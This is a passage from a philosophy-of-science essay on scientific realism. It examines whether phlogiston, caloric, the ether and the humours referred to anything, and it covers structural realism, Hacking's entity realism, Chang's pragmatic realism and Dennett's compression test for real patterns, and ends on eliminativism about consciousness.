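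Scientists can sometimes tell which parts of a theory are responsible for its success before it is replaced, but Psillos needs them to do this reliably. Carnot illustrates the difficulty, since he doubted that heat is conserved but also wrote that denying it would overthrow the whole theory of heat. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy can settle what Lavoisier and Joseph Black thought about whether heat is a substance. That would settle the caloric case, but it would not show how far to trust chemists today.

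The reasons scientists give for a claim can help show whether it will be kept. Lavoisier and Maxwell said that they could not conceive of an alternative, but that depends partly on the person, so it is weaker evidence than a calculation that fails without the claim. Perrin's calculations needed a definite number of particles but did not need the particles to be indivisible, and a reader in 1913 could have seen this without knowing any later physics.

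### Was "phlogiston" a name for oxygen?

A theory can also be about a real thing even if it describes that thing badly. Saul Kripke argued that a name can refer to a person even if everything its users believe about that person is false. The name refers through a chain of speakers leading back to the occasion when someone gave the person that name. Putnam extended the idea to kinds of substance and to theoretical terms. In the simplest version, a scientist introduces a word for the cause of certain phenomena, and the word names that cause, whatever it turns out to be.

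This works well for "electricity", since people with very different theories could all be talking about the cause of the same sparks and shocks, but it works badly for "phlogiston". If Stahl's word named whatever is responsible for burning, and oxygen is responsible, then he was talking about oxygen. "Dephlogisticated air" would then mean air without oxygen, although Priestley used it for oxygen itself. Stahl's claim that metals lose phlogiston when they turn into calx would mean that they lose oxygen, when in fact they gain it. The simple theory also makes it almost impossible for a word to fail to refer, because nearly every phenomenon has some cause for it to name.

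Psillos therefore combines causes with descriptions. In his theory, a term refers to something only if that thing has the properties it would need to produce the phenomena that scientists introduced the term to explain. He calls these properties the term's core causal description. Phlogiston had to leave a burning body, because its escape was supposed to produce the fire. Oxygen does not leave the body, and nothing else fits the description, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

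The same test has a more surprising result for the ether. Psillos thinks its core description was of something that carries light waves and can store energy, which the electromagnetic field does. On this view "ether" referred to the field, and physicists were wrong only about what it was like. But Maxwell thought that the ether had to be material to do its job, so he would have put that in the core description. Stanford suspects that realists choose the core with one eye on modern physics. He has a point about the ether, though the verdict on phlogiston is much safer, since nobody could remove its escape from the theory without also removing its explanation of fire. (Kirwan tried, and lost that explanation.)

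Philip Kitcher instead looks at separate uses of a word. When Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" to mean air without the substance that burning things give off, the phrase named nothing. But he also used it to mean the gas he had made from mercury calx and breathed. The phrase then named oxygen, and he said something true about oxygen when he reported that his chest felt light after breathing it.

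Kitcher's view that some uses of "dephlogisticated air" refer to a real gas and others do not is a natural way to read Priestley's laboratory reports. Christina McLeish objected in 2005 that Kitcher has no adequate way to tell the two kinds of use apart. If Priestley had said, "Dephlogisticated air makes a candle burn brightly because it can absorb so much phlogiston," he would have meant both the gas in the jar and the gas his theory described. He believed they were the same, so nothing in his mind would settle which he meant more.

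Even where Kitcher's reading works, it gives realism little support. Priestley's phrase refers to oxygen exactly when his use of it does not depend on his theory. Stanford points out that if scientists can refer to a thing while being wrong about nearly everything except its effects, successful reference is no reason to trust what today's theories say about atoms. To justify that trust, a realist also has to show that the theories describe atoms correctly.

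The survival of a word is an even poorer guide to what is kept, since scientists may keep a word through a radical change of theory or replace it when much of the theory stays the same. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what people would say now if physicists had kept the words "caloric" and "ether". Psillos himself remarks that physicists might have kept "caloric" as a name for a body's internal energy, which depends only on the body's present state, as caloric was supposed to.

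### Fresnel's equations

Selective realists have had to keep weakening what they ask people to believe. Timothy Lyons objected that the availability of a substitute for a claim is irrelevant to whether scientists used that claim. Peter Vickers and Mario Alai therefore proposed instead that when a claim is useful only because it implies a weaker claim that would be enough by itself, realists should believe only the weaker one. For example, "squeezing air drives out latent caloric" would be replaced by "squeezing air warms it". Vickers noticed that repeating this process might leave only the mathematics.

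Structural realists hold that science reveals the relations among hidden things, but not what those things are in themselves. In 1900, Poincaré answered people who saw "ruins accumulated on ruins" in the history of science by arguing that the equations often outlast the pictures that go with them. His example, which John Worrall revived in 1989, was Fresnel's account of how much light a surface reflects.

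If light strikes glass at an angle i and continues inside it at an angle r, the height of the reflected wave as a fraction of the incoming one is (ignoring signs)

sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

for light that vibrates parallel to the surface, and

tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

for light that vibrates at right angles to that. Squaring the fraction gives the share of the light's energy that is reflected. For ordinary glass and an angle of 45°, r is about 28°, so the glass reflects 9.2% of the first kind of light and 0.8% of the second.

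Fresnel thought his equations for light described the movements of ether particles. In Maxwell's theory, the same equations describe electric and magnetic fields. Nobody had to correct them, and they are still in optics textbooks. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is made of but right about its structure. Being right about the structure explains why his predictions succeeded, so there is no need to claim that he was nearly right about the ether.

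When a theory is replaced, its equations do not usually carry over intact. Newton's law of attraction survives only as an approximation, and we learn very little from the survival of some other equations. Francis Galton thought that each parent contributes a quarter of a child's inherited material, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on back through the generations. The fractions add up to one, and they correctly predict some averages in a large population. But in modern genetics the child gets everything from its parents, about half from each. Stanford argues that Galton's series still follows from modern genetics as a result about averages, but no longer describes how inheritance works.

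Saatsi (2005), in *Re-thinking Scientific Realism*, argues that Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories of light share more than equations. He argues that a theory succeeds because of properties that quite different things can have. Fresnel assumed, for instance, that reflection conserves energy and that the vibrations along the surface match on both sides of it. He had the ether in mind, but fields can meet similar conditions. On this view, a realist can say something about what the two theories have in common physically, not only mathematically.

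### Was phlogiston made of electrons?

Phlogiston theory had few equations, but it described a pattern. In burning, calcination and breathing, one thing loses phlogiston and another takes it up, and smelting reverses the process. James Ladyman argued in 2011 that this pattern survives in modern chemistry as oxidation and reduction, the loss and gain of electrons. Gerhard Schurz had worked out a similar correspondence in 2009. He also proved more generally that, under certain conditions, if an old theory used a hidden property to connect several kinds of observation, and its successor explains the same connections, then some expression in the new theory corresponds to the old property.

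| Process | In phlogiston theory | In terms of electrons |
|---|---|---|
| Lead becomes a calx | lead loses phlogiston | Pb → Pb²⁺ + 2e⁻ |
| Calx becomes lead in hydrogen | calx gains phlogiston | Pb²⁺ + 2e⁻ → Pb |
| Iron dissolves in acid | iron gives up phlogiston as a gas | Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻, and 2H⁺ + 2e⁻ → H₂ |
| Iron displaces copper | phlogiston passes from iron to copper | Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻, and Cu²⁺ + 2e⁻ → Cu |

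The correspondence explains some of phlogiston theory's successes. Hydrogen turned Priestley's calx into lead by giving up electrons to it. The correspondence also explains why hydrogen could not turn zinc calx into metal under Priestley's lens, since zinc gives up electrons more readily than hydrogen does. Metals resemble one another for something like the reason phlogiston chemists gave, because they all have loosely held electrons, which make them shiny and let them conduct electricity. In one respect phlogiston theory's pattern is better than Lavoisier's, which tied burning to oxygen, because iron also burns and loses electrons in chlorine without any oxygen.

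One might go further and say that phlogiston was, loosely speaking, electrons. Their low weight would support this identification, because when 100 grams of lead turn into calx, the electrons involved weigh about half a milligram, so their loss would be very hard to detect.

But those electrons move from the lead to the oxygen, which stays in the calx. The calx therefore contains all the lead's electrons and the oxygen's too, whereas it was supposed to be what remains when the phlogiston has gone. Charcoal is not nearly all electrons, inflammable air also contains protons, and water is full of electrons but does not burn. By Psillos's test, "phlogiston" still names nothing. Chemists had recognised a real kind of process, in which something passes from one substance to another, and had invented a substance to explain it.

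It is less clear whether this counts as structural realism, because the table shows that electrons move, and in which direction, as well as matching one abstract pattern with another. Someone who doubts that chemists know anything about electrons beyond their relations could not use the table to explain why Priestley's experiment worked.

### A structure that almost anything has

The mathematician Max Newman found a more serious problem in 1928, when he reviewed Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If someone says that there are four hidden things and that some relation arranges them in a row, any four things fit that description. In logic, a relation between two things is just a set of ordered pairs, so the pairs cup–shoe, shoe–coin and coin–key form a relation that arranges a cup, a shoe, a coin and a key in a row. A relation for any other arrangement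 can be built the same way. Four things have 16 ordered pairs among them, and therefore 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different two-place relations.

The claim therefore says only that there are at least four things. Russell wrote to Newman to concede the point.

Modern structural realists often state their view with Ramsey's device. Phlogiston theory becomes "There is something that metals contain and that passes into a calx when charcoal turns it into metal." A purely structural version also replaces "contain" and "passes into", and says only that some things stand in some relations, with the right connections to what people observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a sentence is bound to be true if it gets the observable facts right and there are enough things in the world. The purely structural version of phlogiston theory is therefore false only because some of the theory's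 predictions were wrong. If those were corrected, it would be true no matter how little it had to do with what happens in a furnace.

So someone who believes only the pure structure of atomic theory believes that the theory is right about observable things and that there are enough objects. Van Fraassen already accepts the first claim.

One reply is to count only natural relations, such as causing or attracting, which excludes lists like the one about the cup and the shoe. But a structural realist then has to know which relations among hidden things are natural, and that seems to go beyond knowing structure. Another reply is to keep some of the theory's words, especially those that apply to both visible and invisible things, such as "heavier than". Saatsi argues that philosophers have widely misunderstood Newman's problem, and that the strength of the approach depends on which words one removes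 and what logic one uses, but he still finds the resulting position inadequate. Ladyman and others give up Ramsey's device and say that the structure of the world consists of its laws, including what would happen if things were different. A list of pairs doesn't determine what would happen if things were different, so it doesn't count as structure in this sense, but someone who knows the laws that electrons obey already knows quite a lot about electrons.

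The successful examples avoid the problem because they were never purely structural. Fresnel's equations relate particular quantities, such as the brightness of light and its angle, and anybody can check them with a lamp and some glass. It is reasonable to believe those relations and be cautious about the ether, but much less clear that this caution should extend to every fact about what a thing is like in itself.

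To decide where to be cautious in cosmology, Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, recommends believing what all the descriptions that fit the observations have in common. He states this in terms of the information that observations carry. Galaxies behave as if they contain far more mass than astronomers can see, and any adequate theory has to account for that discrepancy, but the data do not show that a particular kind of dark particle is responsible. Profumo's advice is good for dark matter, but it does little to weaken the case for atoms, since nobody has a comparable rival explanation of Perrin's results.

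### An optimistic induction

The ability to tell situations apart seems to survive every change of theory in physics, as Gyenis (2025) argues in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*. Two boxes of gas with the same pressure, temperature and volume have the same description in classical thermodynamics. Statistical mechanics, which also describes the motion of the particles, can distinguish them. It can also distinguish any two boxes that thermodynamics can, because a difference in temperature always involves some difference in the particles.

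Gyenis defines a theory's empirical structure as the way it successfully sorts regions of space and time. A later theory refines this structure if it keeps every distinction the earlier one could correctly draw, and perhaps adds more. General relativity refines the empirical structure of Newton's theory of gravity. If two periods in the history of the solar system differ according to Newton, and his theory fits both, they also differ according to Einstein. Gyenis argues that physics as a whole has always developed this way, and infers that future physics will keep every distinction present physics can correctly draw.

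A new theory may fail to explain something the old one explained. Philosophers call such failures Kuhn losses, after Thomas Kuhn, who pointed them out, and they are the obvious place to look for counterexamples. Gyenis replies that in the known cases, either scientists lost an explanation but not the ability to predict, or physicists went on using the equations concerned. Similarly, in chemistry, Lavoisier could not say why metals resemble one another, but he could tell a metal from a calx as well as Stahl could. Gyenis also excludes distinctions that nobody could really draw. In the early twentieth century, René Blondlot believed he could tell when a new radiation, N-rays, was present, but his apparent ability disappeared under simple precautions against bias.

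This induction is better than the pessimistic one in an important way, because the pattern has a known explanation. Physicists would be very unlikely to discard the only theory that could distinguish two situations. But that is a fact about how physicists choose theories, and it would hold even if every theory they chose were wrong about unobservable things. Gyenis accepts this and says that both inductions could be right. Empirical structure can survive when no entity does, so its survival is not evidence that atoms exist.

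### What is left of the humours

Psillos's method can hardly be applied to humoral medicine, because physicians based their correct predictions on experience, not on any claim about humours. The Hippocratic idea that bad air causes some diseases led to useful advice, but it does not mention humours either. The nineteenth-century miasma theory, a later relative of that idea, is a bigger problem for realists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dana Tulodziecki has argued that it is a counterexample even to the rule Vickers and Alai proposed.

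Theories of reference work better for some humours than for others. "Blood" referred to blood, and "yellow bile" often referred to the bile that the liver makes. If "black bile" referred to whatever causes quartan fevers, as the simple causal theory would allow, it referred to *Plasmodium malariae*, a parasite unknown to Greek physicians. Psillos's theory avoids this result, because a parasite is not a bodily fluid that causes illness when there is too much of it. On Kitcher's view, a physician who wrote that a patient had vomited black bile may have been referring to partly digested blood, and may have been right. But he would then have been describing what he saw, and his being right would not support humoral theory.

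The humours also had a structure, with four fluids, four seasons and two pairs of opposite qualities. Nothing in modern medicine matches this structure in the way that the transfer of electrons matches the exchange of phlogiston. *Nature of Man* linked longer gaps between attacks of fever to smaller amounts of bile, but in malaria the gaps depend on how long the parasites take to multiply in the blood, about 48 hours for *Plasmodium vivax* and 72 for *Plasmodium malariae*. The resemblance to modern talk of keeping salts and hormones in balance is too loose to count, since almost any theory of health could be described as a theory of balance.

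The distinction between tertian and quartan fevers has survived. If Gyenis's test applied to medicine as well as physics, humoral medicine would pass it on this point, and so would an Empiricist who had no opinion about humours.

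## Intervention, coherence and compression as tests of reality

Judging an entity by its theory's predictions requires working out which parts of the theory led to its successful predictions, and this can be hard, as it is with Fresnel's ether. Some philosophers look instead at what people can do with an entity, or how much it shortens a description of the facts.

### Using one thing to study another

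The philosopher Ian Hacking said he became a realist after hearing about a search for quarks, particles that carry a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. Some physicists at Stanford hoped to find one on its own. They levitated a small ball of niobium, slowly changed its charge, and checked whether the charge passed through zero or stopped a third of a unit away. Hacking's slogan, "If you can spray them then they are real", came from a friend's account of how they changed the charge. They sprayed the ball with electrons to lower it, or with positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons, to raise it.

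The physicists used positrons as a tool for investigating something else and were not testing whether positrons exist. Hacking thought this was a better reason for belief than any explanation, because explanations always have possible rivals. Boaz Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, adds that Hacking asks people to believe only a "modest number of home truths" about these entities, such as their mass and charge, rather than a full theory of them.

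Nancy Cartwright reached a similar view, known as entity realism, by thinking about causes. Ruyant explains in *Extracting Ontological Commitments from Experimental Practice* that Cartwright noticed physicists use several incompatible theoretical treatments of one experiment but accept only one account of what caused what. She concluded that experiments can establish causes without establishing the theories.

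The test is strict. According to Miller, Hacking's version excludes neutrinos and black holes. Hacking wrote in 1983 that doubts about atoms had been "very sensible" a century earlier. Even Perrin's work with resin would not strictly pass, because he handled the grains and inferred the molecules. But atoms soon passed, when Rutherford's laboratory fired helium nuclei (alpha particles) at gold foil to study the inside of gold atoms. In 1993 physicists at IBM arranged 48 iron atoms in a ring on a copper surface to study the waves of the electrons trapped inside.

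### What Priestley was handling

Priestley seems to pass the test too. When he turned lead calx into lead with inflammable air, he was by his own account using phlogiston as a tool.

According to Ruyant, the philosopher Mauricio Suárez answers that Priestley had good reason to believe in phlogiston, but chemists later collected stronger evidence of the same kind for oxygen, and it overturned Priestley's. On this view, inferring that an entity exists from its use is reliable but not infallible.

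The home truths Priestley needed were that the gas comes from metals in acid, that it burns, and that hot lead calx absorbs it and becomes metal. These are all true of hydrogen, the gas he was using. He did not need the further claim that charcoal and metals contain the same substance as the gas. More experiments of the same kind could test that claim, and it did badly with zinc calx, which charcoal turned into metal but the gas did not. Electrons do better on this point, because those from a hot wire and those from a radioactive source follow equally curved paths in the same magnetic field if they have the same speed.

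Priestley's case also counts against one reading of Hacking's argument. On this reading, which Miller considers, if physicists cannot use electrons without believing they are real, perhaps the rest of us should defer to that belief. Miller objects that religious people may be unable to practise their religion without believing in God, but this does not oblige anyone else to believe. Priestley could hardly have described his experiment without mentioning phlogiston, but the experiment would have worked equally well for someone who had never heard of it.

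A physician who opened a vein was certainly handling blood, but to meet the entity realist's standard he also had to be able to use it to produce an effect elsewhere, in this case curing a fever by correcting an imbalance. Louis's figures gave no good reason to think that bleeding did this reliably. Black bile fails the test more plainly, because no physician could add it to a healthy person to start a quartan fever, or remove it alone to stop one.

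Doctors later gained this kind of control over malaria parasites. In 1917 the Austrian psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg began injecting patients who had advanced syphilis with blood from a malaria patient, because he thought a high fever would help them. After several attacks he ended the malaria with quinine. He was using the parasite as a tool against another disease, which is what Hacking's test requires and what nobody managed to do with a humour.

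### Can people use something that does not exist?

Axel Gelfert has objected that physicists also manipulate things that are not real, such as the quasi-particles called phonons. A phonon is a wave of vibration that travels through a crystal, somewhat as a wave travels round a stadium while the spectators stay at their seats. Physicists can create phonons, detect them and use them much as they use particles. But according to Gelfert, even someone who accepts only basic, well-established facts knows that the crystal really consists of atoms and electrons.

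Ruyant asks why we can't believe in both phonons and atoms. Even if phonons depend on atoms, they may still exist. He also thinks an entity realist who excludes phonons will have trouble with tables. If someone removes a table's atoms one by one, there is no particular atom whose removal makes the table cease to exist. Some philosophers conclude that there are no tables, only atoms arranged in the shape of one. But Hacking wanted to reason about electrons as people reason about everyday objects, which they believe are real because of what they can do with them. If that reasoning fails for tables, it loses most of its appeal.

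Ruyant then asks what makes something a table or a chair. A broken chair is still a chair, so being a chair can't just mean being fit to sit on. Amie Thomasson proposes that a chair is something a person largely succeeded in making as a chair. If so, what counts as a chair depends on people's intentions. Money depends on people even more obviously, and it exists. Ruyant concludes that entity realists should stop requiring real things to be mind-independent and use "exist" as people ordinarily do.

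Ruyant makes a good case for keeping phonons and tables, but a weaker one for giving up mind-independence. A phonon depends on a crystal, but it would cross the crystal even if nobody had ever thought of phonons. He considers the reply that electrons, unlike chairs, occur in nature without human help, and answers that we could know this only by trusting a theory, which entity realists want to avoid. But knowing this takes fairly little theory. In 1932 Carl Anderson photographed the tracks of cosmic-ray particles in a cloud chamber, and some curved as an electron's would, but in the opposite direction. These tracks came from positrons that had not been made in a laboratory.

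### Chang's case for the reality of phlogiston

Hasok Chang, who thinks chemists gave up phlogiston too soon, welcomes the result that phlogiston might pass Hacking's test. In *Pragmatic Realism*, Chang (2016) calls an activity coherent if its actions fit together to achieve its aim, as in lighting a match or riding a bicycle. He proposes that an entity is real if a coherent activity that aims at knowledge relies on its existence and basic properties. In *If you can spray phlogiston, is it real?*, Chang puts the same idea in terms of concepts. Under this proposal, which still excludes ghosts, we should regard whatever a concept is supposed to refer to as real if the concept plays a significant part in a coherent system of practice.

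Chang gives other examples besides phlogiston. In 1800 William Herschel spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism and found that a thermometer warmed up in the dark space beyond the red end. Physicists now say he had discovered infrared radiation, but Herschel thought he was directing rays of caloric at the thermometer, which looks a lot like spraying. Chang also mentions orbitals, the regions in which chemists picture individual electrons moving within a molecule. Strictly speaking, quantum theory does not assign each electron its own orbital, but chemists routinely use orbitals with success.

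Chang argues that it begs the question to reject the test on the grounds that phlogiston and caloric are not real. We believe in tables because sight, touch and movement fit together when we deal with them, and he thinks phlogiston had the same kind of support within the range where it worked. He grants that nature exists independently of us but says we can't describe it apart from our practices. Reality in his sense comes in degrees, and people can lose their grounds for calling something real.

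Chang acknowledges that people might hold a belief that contributes nothing to their success. To test for this, he proposes denying the belief and seeing whether the activity still works. Physicists can solve Maxwell's equations while denying that the ether exists, so the ether is unnecessary for solving them, even though Maxwell needed it to arrive at them.

This remedy is awkward for phlogiston. A chemist who denies that phlogiston exists can still heat lead calx in inflammable air and get lead. Phlogiston theory supplied only a reason to try the experiment. If that is enough to make phlogiston real, then whatever a mistaken theory posits is real as long as the theory leads someone to a good experiment.

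Critics have raised a related objection using an example from cell biology. Biologists use a dye that sticks to DNA and glows blue under a fluorescence microscope to find a cell's nucleus. Someone who wrongly believes that the dye sticks to the membrane around the nucleus will still find the nucleus about 95% of the time, because the DNA stays inside it except for about an hour a day while the cell divides. Her activity is coherent by most standards and relies on her belief, so on Chang's account the belief seems to be true.

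Chang could reply that the correct belief works every time, but a false belief can work just as often. The dye prefers certain parts of the DNA, yet someone who thinks it sticks equally to all parts will find the nucleus as often as someone who knows better. The critics suggest requiring that success be systematic. That would help, because the belief about the membrane fails when cells divide, much as phlogiston theory failed when chemists weighed things. It would also bring Chang's test much closer to the realist's demand for success in new kinds of cases.

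Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, raises a different worry, that Chang lets individuals judge whether their own activities are coherent. Guy Patin, the Paris physician who praised bleeding, would surely have judged his medicine coherent. Chang does set limits. For example, people must not deceive themselves, and their success must be causally connected to mind-independent reality. Dewulf argues that these limits conflict with Chang's wish to treat scientific success like success in daily life. Dewulf suggests relying instead on the community and history of a practice, but admits that this is in tension with Chang's defence of truth and progress. Patin's medicine would also have met that standard, since the medical community had approved of bleeding for about two thousand years.

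Chang's own test for superfluous beliefs handles the humours much better. The Empiricists in effect applied it in antiquity, since they could forecast quartan fevers without believing in black bile.

### Patterns and shorter descriptions

Daniel Dennett proposed another test in *Real Patterns* (1991), while considering whether beliefs exist. He says that data contain a real pattern if there is a description of them shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If no such description exists, the data are random.

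Suppose a printer is meant to fill a strip of 1,000 cells with alternating runs of ten black and ten white cells, but prints 100 cells, chosen at random, in the wrong colour. We can measure the length of a description in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

1. A full list takes 1,000 bits, one for each cell.
2. The stripe rule gives the intended colour of every cell, so a shorter description only has to add the exceptions. Listing their positions doesn't help. Each position takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so 100 positions take about 1,000 bits.
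3. It is more efficient to number every possible set of 100 exceptions and state the number of the right one. There are about 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ such sets, and log₂ of that is 464, so the number takes 464 bits. A few more bits tell the reader that there are 100 exceptions.

If the printer gets each cell wrong with probability p, the average number of bits needed per cell, apart from the rule, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

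With p = 0.1 this is 0.469, or 469 bits for 1,000 cells. The table assumes that stating the stripe rule takes 30 bits.

| Cells in the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the rule | Shorter than the full list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 111 | yes |
| 10% | 469 | 499 | yes |
| 25% | 811 | 841 | yes |
| 40% | 971 | 1,001 | no |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,030 | no |

At 50% the rule is useless, because a cell that ought to be black is as likely to be white.

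Dennett's favourite illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell is off. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. No cell moves, but anyone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in 400 steps without calculating the state of each cell. A phonon is real in the same way, because it is a pattern in what the atoms do and describing it saves a great deal of calculation.

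Atoms do very well on the compression test. Avogadro's number links quantities as different as the spread of resin grains and the amount of helium produced by radium, which would otherwise have to be listed separately.

Phlogiston also passes the compression test, up to a point. Suppose a chemist wants to record which of ten metals displaces which from solution. There are 45 pairs, so a full list takes 45 bits. Bergman's table of how strongly calces attract phlogiston ranks the metals, and the ranking determines which metal in each pair displaces the other. Ten metals have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so stating the right one takes about 22 bits. With twenty metals, the list takes 190 bits and the ranking about 61.

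In the case of humours, the rhythm of a quartan fever is a real pattern. A physician can replace a ninety-day diary of the fever with "every third day, starting today". Adding black bile to the description doesn't shorten it any further, because physicians inferred its amount from the illness itself and would have to record it separately for each patient.

### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett points out that two people can find different patterns in the same data and both be right. Jones uses the stripe rule and accepts that it will be wrong about 10% of the cells. Brown notices some order in Jones's exceptions and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong about only 5%. Specifying Brown's exceptions takes 286 bits, so if his rule takes 213 bits to state, his whole description is 499 bits long, the same as Jones's. Both could make money by betting on the next cell.

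More data would separate them, because each has to state his rule only once. For 10,000 cells, Jones needs about 4,720 bits and Brown about 3,077. But other ties can last however much data is added. Suppose two equally simple rules each get 100 cells in every 1,000 wrong. They are both wrong about the same 90 cells, and they disagree about 20 others, where each is right half the time, with no pattern to which one is right. Someone who used both rules would save only about 15 bits in every 1,000 cells, which may not be worth the trouble of applying a second rule.

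Dennett thinks that two conflicting descriptions of a person's beliefs may both predict her behaviour well, with no deeper fact to settle what she really believes. Two observers might disagree, for example, about whether a woman intends to kill herself, and a single outcome would not show that either had the worse description overall. He may be right about beliefs, but in the dispute between phlogiston and oxygen, further experiments favoured oxygen.

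### Leaving out the patterns nobody needs

If any shorter description reveals something real, there will be a great many real things. James Ladyman and Don Ross, who hold a form of structural realism, tried to limit the number in a 2007 book. They require that a real pattern support predictions about cases nobody has yet observed, and that it not be redundant. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, restate these conditions with K(D), the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data D, and K(D|P), the length of the shortest program that prints D when it can also consult P. In their version, P is a real pattern if there are some data D such that

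- K(D|P) is less than K(D), so P tells us something about the data;
- nothing simpler than P is enough to reproduce the whole of D.

Suñé and Martínez show that this test is too permissive. They join three random strings of 200 megabytes each and write the result out twice to make D, which is 1,200 megabytes long. A program of just over 600 megabytes can print D. The first of the three strings, A₁, is a genuine pattern in D, since a program that can consult it needs only about 400 megabytes. They then create Q by attaching 200 megabytes of meaningless digits to A₁. Q is just as helpful as A₁, and nothing simpler than Q can reproduce all of D, so Q counts as real even though half of it is noise.

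Their solution is to call Q dispensable if there is some simpler P for which

K(D|P and Q) = K(D|P)

Someone who already has P gains nothing by adding Q. This excludes Q, because A₁ does everything Q does and is shorter. They also warn that the data must come from actual research, since otherwise anyone could make a random string "real" by writing it out twice and calling the result data.

Phlogiston is rather like Q. It combines a useful fact, the order in which metals displace one another, with the claim that a particular substance leaves one metal and enters another. The order alone gives all the same displacement results in fewer words. The same would be true of electrons if displacement were the only evidence. But electrons also account for the voltage of a battery made from two of the metals and the weight of copper that a current deposits, neither of which can be derived from the order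 alone.

### Is every pattern real?

McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues that no such conditions can work. Any set of measurements equals any pattern we like plus whatever is left over. Oceanographers find several patterns in the height of the sea. One comes from the Earth's rotation and makes the sea's surface about twenty kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles. Another comes from variations in gravity and makes the sea around Iceland about 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. This second pattern is noise to someone studying rotation but evidence to someone studying gravity. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are, because something must have caused each part of the measurements.

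His last step is a mistake. If a shopper buys two items for £6 and £4, the bill is £10. That is also £7 plus £3, but neither item cost £7. A total can have causes even if some ways of dividing it don't correspond to those causes.

McAllister has a better argument against compression. Suppose a real cause produces one pattern in some data, and a second pattern is there only by accident. By changing the other influences on the experiment, we could make the accidental pattern give the shorter description. So compression in one experiment is not a safe guide to which pattern has a real cause. But we would have to arrange the other influences specially each time, and an accidental pattern would be very unlikely to keep appearing in experiments as different as those with resin and radium. In earlier work, McAllister criticised appeals to agreement between sets of data. Such agreement is the main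 evidence for atoms, though, and his argument about a single experiment doesn't weaken it.

### Whether reality comes in degrees

Some descriptions save more bits than others, so Dennett's test seems to make reality a matter of degree. A sceptic could then say that atoms are merely more real than phlogiston, in the sense that positing them shortens the description of more facts. That is very close to saying the two differ only in explanatory power.

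The strip of cells suggests why we shouldn't define reality this way. With 40% of the cells in the wrong colour, the description using stripes takes 1,001 bits, one more than the full list, so by this definition the 1,000 cells contain no pattern of stripes. If the printer produces another 1,000 cells in the same way, the description takes 1,972 bits and the list takes 2,000, so now there is a pattern. But the printer was following the stripe rule all along, and it would be odd to say that the extra cells made the stripes real when they only made them detectable. Compression is better understood as evidence that a pattern is real, and evidence can come in degrees even when what it supports does not.

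Dennett might reply that he is defining patterns in data, not the processes that produce them. He describes two ways of making nearly the same picture. One prints sharp stripes and then adds noise, while the other starts with blurred bands and sharpens them. He says it can be reasonable to ignore the difference and use the stripes. This works for predicting the next cell in the picture, but people who ask whether phlogiston exists want to know what produces the pattern, and phlogiston chemists were wrong about that even though they had found a real pattern.

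The test gives instrumentalists some support. Dennett lets his readers decide whether his view is a kind of realism or instrumentalism. Ladyman and Ross, whom Suñé and Martínez quote, accept a version of instrumentalism about "self-subsistent individual objects, chairs and electrons alike". Their view, like Quine's, puts atoms on a par with chairs rather than with phlogiston.

Compression also can't explain why we should believe in particles rather than in equations that leave them out. Perrin's equations contain much the same information with or without Avogadro's number, and neither version is much shorter. The case for particles depends more on what physicists can do with them, as when Rutherford's laboratory used alpha particles to investigate gold foil. An instrumentalist who treats the particles only as a way of shortening a table of results can't explain what was hitting the foil.

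## The claim that consciousness is like phlogiston

Dennett devised his test of real patterns while asking whether beliefs exist. Philosophers have asked the same about consciousness, and some have compared it with phlogiston. In *Consciousness*, Patricia Churchland (1983) wrote that even highly respected concepts sometimes "come unstuck", and her examples included phlogiston, the ether and possession by demons.

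Written out in steps, the comparison is an argument:

1. Consciousness is a posit of everyday psychology, which people use to explain what they and others say and do.
2. Scientists drop a posit once they can explain the same facts better without it, as chemists dropped phlogiston.
3. Neuroscientists will one day explain what people say and do better without mentioning consciousness.
4. So scientists will drop consciousness.

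Many philosophers reject step 1, because they think experience is what a theory of the mind has to explain. Step 3 is a forecast. The conclusion is only about what scientists will do, so anyone who also concludes that consciousness does not exist needs a further premise.

### From beliefs to experience

The best-known argument of this kind was about beliefs and desires. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) called everyday talk about the mind "folk psychology" and argued that it is a theory with laws, much like physics. A physicist who knows that a force of 10 newtons acts on a 5-kilogram body can calculate its acceleration. Similarly, if we know that a man believes both that it is raining and that rain means no match, we can logically infer that he probably also believes there will be no match. But like any theory, folk psychology could be false,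 and the beliefs and desires it posits may not exist.

Churchland thought folk psychology was a poor theory and expected neuroscientists to replace it. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, learning or how a fielder catches a ball on the run, and that it had hardly improved since Sophocles. People have also stopped applying it to much of the world, including storms, which their ancestors explained by the fury of the sea.

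These complaints are weaker than they look, because a theory can leave much unexplained and still be right about what exists. In 1860 nobody could make the kinetic theory fit the heat capacities of gases, but the theory was right that gases consist of molecules.

van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus Have a Labcoat in His Closet?*, accept that Churchland's argument is valid but deny that folk psychology is an empirical theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that eliminativists can manage without this premise. They need only say that our concepts of mental states attribute certain properties to those states, and that nothing has those properties. But van der Burg and Eardley also complain that Churchland relies on a promissory note about future neuroscience, and weakening the premise does nothing about that.

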